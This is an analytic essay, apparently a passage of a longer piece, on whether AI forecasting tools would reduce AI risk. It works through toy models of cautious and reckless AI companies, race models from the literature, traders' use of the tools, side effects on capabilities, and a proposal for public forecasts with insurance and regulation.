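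He had some good reasons. The tools have a proven record on elections and other events up to about a year ahead, and an unprecedented treaty about a new technology is very different. He also points out that AI experts, including many safety advocates, have predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. This reason is weaker than it looks, because the experts' advantage was mostly in predicting what AI could do. A treaty depends largely on politics, and even Kokotajlo, who had a good record on the technology, was mostly wrong about politics.

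A better defence is that a 1% chance can be worth pursuing. Suppose the campaign costs $100 million and the treaty would prevent harm worth $1 trillion. The campaign would pay for itself if it raised the chance of a treaty by more than 0.01 percentage points. Alexander could have accepted the forecast and still supported the campaign.

But the forecast limits how much the campaign can achieve. If the tools assumed the campaign would continue, and the total chance is 1%, the campaign adds at most one percentage point. Someone who had thought it was adding ten points should cut their estimate of its value by at least nine-tenths, then ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

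Alexander also decided that the question was unsuitable for the tools only after seeing their answers. In the same essay he was comfortable with their forecasts about respiratory infections in 2040, another long-range question. If he makes exceptions only for answers he dislikes, he can never use the tools to correct his own views. He could have given their answers partial weight. Someone who starts at 20% and gives a 1% forecast a quarter of the weight should come down to about 15%. Alexander doesn't state his own probability, so readers can't tell how large the disagreement was.

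I think he was right to keep supporting the treaty but wrong to set the number aside. It would have been more useful to ask the tools how likely the treaty is if the movement keeps spending and how likely it is if the movement stops. Both answers from FutureSearch would have cost about $16. The tools might well be bad at such questions, but to disagree with their answers he would have had to say how much difference he expects the campaign to make.

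## Models and observed use: whether cautious and reckless actors gain alike

Better forecasts can make an AI company safer if it has underestimated the harm its models could do. They help much less if the company knows the risk and accepts it because most of the harm would fall on other people. Both kinds of company can buy the same tools or build them cheaply.

### Two companies with the same tool

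Two companies face the same release decision as before, in which delay costs 10 and the harm would cost 200. The cautious one counts the whole harm, so its threshold is still 5%. The reckless one counts only the 20 it would lose itself, in lawsuits and lost customers, so its threshold is 10/20, or 50%.

Suppose both companies use Tool A, which divides models with an average risk of 8% into two equal groups, one with a 2% risk and the other with a 14% risk. The reckless company releases any model with a forecast risk below 50%, so it still releases them all, and its chance of causing harm stays at 8%. The cautious company starts releasing the safer half, which raises its chance of causing harm from zero to 1%.

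The result is different if only 4% of models would do harm. Without a tool, the cautious company releases all of them, because 4% is below its threshold. If a tool splits them into two equal groups, with risks of 1% and 7%, the cautious company delays the riskier group, and its chance of causing harm falls from 4% to 0.5%. The reckless company still releases everything, so its chance stays at 4%.

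A tool therefore makes a cautious company safer only if the company would otherwise have released too much. That is probably the more realistic case, since even AI companies that describe themselves as careful release new models every few months.

A tool that could pick out very dangerous models would affect the reckless company too. Suppose that 8% of models are harmful overall, and the tool assigns a 60% chance of harm to one model in ten and 2.2% to the rest. The reckless company would delay the models at 60%, because its own expected loss from releasing one, 12, is more than it would lose by delaying. Its chance of causing harm would fall from 8% to 2%. But it would delay only models with a risk above 50%, so it would still release a model with a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe.

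Reckless companies can also ask the tool different questions, such as whether a regulator will fine them. Suppose a regulator fines companies 50 for releasing a model without safety tests, and the tests cost 10. A company that cares only about money will run the tests if the chance of a fine is above 20%. If it knows only that the regulator fines 25% of offenders, it will always run them. If a tool can distinguish cases with a 10% chance of a fine from equally common cases with a 40% chance, the company will skip the tests half the time. Forecasting tools have their best record on political and economic events in the near future, so they may be better at predicting what a regulator will do than what a new model will do.

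### Companies that are reckless by mistake

Some companies take too much risk because they have the facts wrong. Suppose a company counts the whole harm but believes its probability is 1%, when it is really 8%. The company releases every model. If it sees and trusts a forecast of 8%, it will delay them all, and its chance of causing harm will fall from 8% to zero. With Tool A, the chance would fall to 1%.

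The company needs to trust the forecast a good deal. To move from 1% past its threshold of 5%, it has to give more than 57% of the weight to a forecast of 8%. The players in Liu and Sinchaisri's city-manager game gave about two-thirds of the weight to advice from two AI systems, which would be just enough. If the forecast were 14%, the company would need to give it only 31% of the weight.

The harder problem is that the company sees no reason to use the tool. If it is sure that the risk is 1%, it expects the forecast to be 1% too, so by its own calculation the forecast is worth nothing.

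Competition also favours the company that most underestimates the risk. Suppose five companies have each built a model with an 8% risk, and their estimates are right on average but vary with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The lowest of the five estimates will typically be about 4.5%. That company will release its model, even though the average estimate was correct and well above the threshold for release. A forecast that all five could see would help.

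Forecasts can correct a company's mistaken belief about the harm, but they can't make it care about the 180 that would fall on other people. It is often hard to tell whether a company is mistaken or indifferent, because one that wants to release a model also has a motive to believe the model is safe. Its response to a forecast from a tool it already trusts on other subjects would be some evidence of which it is.

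### Companies in a race

A company that takes into account all the harm it could cause may still take risks if it fears a rival will build advanced AI first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled such a race and found that it can become more dangerous when competitors know more about each other.

In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

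Suppose two such enemies have skills of 1.6 and 1.5, on a possible range from 0 to 2. If each team knows only its own skill, it does best to set its safety level at half that skill. The stronger team chooses 0.8 and wins, and the chance of disaster is 20%. If each knows both skills, the weaker team will give up all its safety to try to win, for a score of 1.5. The stronger team can then keep a safety level of only 0.1 without falling behind, and the chance of disaster is 90%. But if the weaker team's skill were 0.4, the stronger team could choose full safety and still win.

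Knowing the rival's skill therefore makes close races more dangerous and one-sided races safer. Averaged over all possible skills, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| | Teams know neither skill | Each knows its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enmity 1, skills from 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Enmity 0.5, skills from 0 to 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

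Armstrong and colleagues point out the exception in the second row. When enmity is low and skill matters less, it can be safer for teams to know each other's skill than to know only their own.

In this model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck, so that a team with a lower score has some chance of winning. They found that sharing information about capabilities is dangerous only when small leads are nearly decisive. In one of their simulations, sharing is safer than secrecy when a lead of 0.1 gives less than about a 65% chance of winning, because nobody then gains much by cutting corners.

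AI companies have overtaken one another many times, which suggests that small leads have not been decisive so far. That could change if one company's AI became good enough at AI research to let the company keep extending its lead. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect leads to matter more late in a race, citing the atomic bomb. Scientists in several countries were still publishing work on nuclear fission at the start of World War II, and secrecy and spending grew as a weapon began to seem achievable.

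They also describe a case in which a bad forecast probably made a race worse. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959, and the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961, when the United States had 40 missiles, it learned that the Soviet Union had four. Hendrycks and his co-author hoped better forecasts would keep countries from overrating their rivals in this way. But even after this correction, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which suggests that correcting a forecast may do little once budgets and factories depend on it.

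Telling a company that it is behind could also lead it to cut corners. In the models, a team that knows it has little chance of winning has less reason to do so, but *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports the opposite in its title.

Both models treat the race as a single decision, but real companies can watch each other and respond. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses two firms that each decide when to stop developing a technology. Roughly, a firm continues as long as the percentage that another month of development would add to its profits is greater than the percentage chance of a disaster that would end them. If a month adds 3% to profits, the firm continues at a 2% risk of disaster, but at a 4% risk it would rather stop, provided its rival stops too.

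If each firm can see at once when the other stops, both stop at about that point. If they find out slowly, both may race until there is a disaster. They always race if each thinks the other is likely to continue whatever happens. But more transparency isn't always better, because at moderate levels of trust, finding out faster can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

A second paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), concerns firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research catches up. It finds that the firms race when the risk of disaster is low and hold back when it is high. At intermediate levels, either can happen. Restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced models, because one can build a lead before its rival notices.

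The firms in these two papers care only about their own profits, so they are reckless in the sense used here. They hold back because a disaster would ruin them too. Both papers assume that the firms know how great the risk is. If the firms don't know, a trusted forecast of high risk to themselves could lead both to slow down. A forecast of low risk could also lead them to start racing again, even if the remaining risk to everyone else was serious.

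A forecasting tool can affect a race between companies by informing them about the danger or about each other. Forecasts of the danger seem safer to share. Forecasts of rivals' progress could speed up a close race, unless the companies have already agreed to slow down and need to check that everyone is doing so.

### Who uses the tools

The best-known users are traders. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander reports that one founder of a forecasting company told him his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Another said his company was beating the stock market by 25%.

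These are the founders' own claims, but if the first is true, luck is a poor explanation. At fair prices, someone who starts with $35 and adds no more money has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever reaching $2 million. The founder also said he couldn't repeat the gain, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and other people's AIs were now competing for the rest.

Bridgewater tested its AIA Forecaster on 1,610 questions from a prediction market. Alur and colleagues report that the tool did slightly worse than the market's prices, but that a combination of the two did better than the prices alone. A trader can profit from a forecast that is less accurate overall than the market price if it contains information the price doesn't reflect.

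Much less is public about other users. Alur and colleagues mention that militaries use forecasting to assess threats and predict conflicts, but that includes older statistical methods. AI companies enter their models on ForecastBench, but that doesn't show that their managers consult the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute describes an influence on company scaling policies, but it came mainly from studies of human forecasters. Funders have paid for a lot of research on the tools, and before making a grant they might ask a question like Alexander's about halving the rate of colds, which a new philanthropic project hopes to do. But Alexander asked it as a writer who wanted to try the tool.

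The people with the strongest reason to pay for good forecasts therefore have little to do with decisions about AI risk. Their trades do help the public in one way, by moving market prices that anyone can read towards the tools' forecasts. But this happens only for questions that enough people want to bet on, such as elections and interest rates.

### Side effects on AI capabilities

A separate objection is that training AI to forecast makes it more capable in general, and so brings the dangers closer. In their forum post, Hendrycks and his co-author quoted the saying that the essence of intelligence is prediction, and wrote that people should discourage the work if it appeared to improve general capabilities.

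Hendrycks and Mazeika propose a test for research that aims to improve safety. Researchers should measure how much a method improves safety and how much it improves general abilities, such as accuracy on ordinary tasks. The method should improve safety more than normal progress would have, ideally without changing general abilities. Their example is teaching image classifiers to notice unfamiliar inputs. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this, so a method passes only if its classifiers do better than others of similar accuracy.

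Forecasting research gets a mixed result on this test. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on about 52,000 questions that software had written from news articles. The model's calibration also improved on benchmarks unrelated to forecasting. This side effect is fairly harmless, since Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that safety researchers work on calibration rather than plain accuracy. But Chandak and colleagues found that they had to reward accuracy as well, because the model explored too little on hard questions when they rewarded only a version of the Brier score.

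Training a model to do its own research is harder to defend, because a model that gets better at finding and weighing evidence on the web will presumably get better at many other things too, including some dangerous ones. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) describes a small open model that learned to forecast by learning to search. After training on about 2,100 questions, it scored about the same as Anthropic's much larger Claude Opus 4.5 on a version of the Brier score (0.254 against 0.256, where lower is better) and cost about a twentieth as much to run.

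Defenders of forecasting research reply that general models are learning to forecast anyway, and there is good evidence for this. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reports that ordinary language models with no special tuning score over 61 on ForecastBench's scale, where guessing scores 50. Members of the public score 62.8, the best specialised tools 68.8 and superforecasters 68.9. General models are therefore more than halfway from guessing to superforecasters. Alexander estimates that they are only about six months behind the specialised tools.

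If general models will forecast equally well six months later, research on specialised tools adds little to AI's general capabilities, but it also adds little to the supply of good forecasts. Traders would pay for much of the work anyway. Under Hendrycks and Mazeika's test, a safety researcher has to improve on what would have happened by default, and a slightly better score on election questions probably doesn't meet that standard.

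Some useful work seems unlikely to happen by default. Traders have little reason to find out whether tools can distinguish a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, or to forecast how a licensing rule would affect accidents, because few people bet on such questions. They have no reason to help a regulator use a forecast. Research on these problems would also do less to make AI more capable, especially if it concerns how people choose questions and make decisions.

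Keeping the tools away from reckless companies isn't realistic. Chandak and colleagues have released their model, data and code, and the model in *Do Your Own Research* costs about one cent per question. AI companies also own the most capable general models and could build a good forecasting tool within weeks.

### Private tools and public forecasts

A private forecast can help only if its owner wants to act on it. If the forecast is public, other people can use it to pressure a company that doesn't want to act.

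Insurance is the clearest example. Suppose the law makes the reckless company pay for all the harm it causes and requires it to insure against the cost. Suppose also that 8% of models are harmful, and that a public tool sorts them into two halves, one with 2% harmful and the other with 14%. An insurer would charge at least 4 for each model in the safer half and 28 for each in the riskier half. Delay costs 10, so the company now delays the riskier half, just as the cautious company does. Its chance of causing harm falls from 8% to 1%.

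This result depends mostly on the liability law. Without the tool, the insurer would charge 16 for every model and the company would release none of them, so the forecast helps mainly by letting the company release the safer ones. But if only 4% of models were harmful, the insurer would charge 8 for each, and the company would release them all. A tool that sorted the models into 1% and 7% risks would raise the price for the riskier half to 14. The company would then release only the safer half, and the chance of harm would fall from 4% to 0.5%. Insurance can't do this for the worst catastrophes, because no insurer could pay for them.

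A regulator could use public forecasts in a similar way, by requiring extra tests for any model whose forecast is above a fixed level. The company could still dispute the forecast, but it would have to do so publicly. Journalists and the company's own staff could ask why it was going ahead with a model with a forecast of 14%. This approach would also reach companies that are reckless by mistake and would never have consulted a forecasting tool themselves.

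Forecasting tools are less likely to help voters. Alexander points out that people already have AI systems that could correct many of their false beliefs, and mostly don't consult them. He thinks trust might grow over many years if the tools make some very good public forecasts. Harford cites research in which Tetlock and colleagues found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to make people less polarised. A public forecasting service might therefore do more good if people could enter their own forecasts alongside the tool's.

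A company can give a private tool its confidential test results, which is a large advantage. Regulators could offset this advantage by requiring companies to share the results with an independent forecaster, who would publish the probability but not the details.

Most forecasting tools use models from the leading AI companies, so a company's model might estimate the risks of its own successor. Harford does not find it wholly reassuring that the world's most powerful companies would control these systems, because predictions are often attempts to shape the future. A public service could reduce this problem by combining tools that use models from several companies, including open models that anyone can inspect.

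People who dislike a forecast also need a way to check it. *LEAP* describes a method in which a language model judges each piece of evidence separately and a fixed formula combines the judgments. Suppose a model has a 4% chance of being dangerous before it fails a safety test that dangerous models fail three times as often as safe ones. The odds rise from 1 in 24 to 3 in 24, which is a probability of 11%. If the company says the test was faulty, anyone can remove it and see the forecast return to 4%. The judgments could still be wrong, but critics could identify the one they dispute.

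Public forecasts could do harm too. Companies might fill the web with reassuring material to lower their forecast risk. If the service published how near each company was to the next breakthrough, it could make a close race worse. It would be better to start by forecasting the probability and size of harm from each major release, and how much particular safeguards would reduce the risk.

At $8 per forecast, such a service could update 200 questions every week for about $83,000 a year, though the people who write the questions and explain the answers would cost much more. It is hard to charge for information that everyone can read, so governments or charities would have to fund the service. For a funder who wants to reduce AI risk, it looks like a better use of money than another tool that companies can consult in private.
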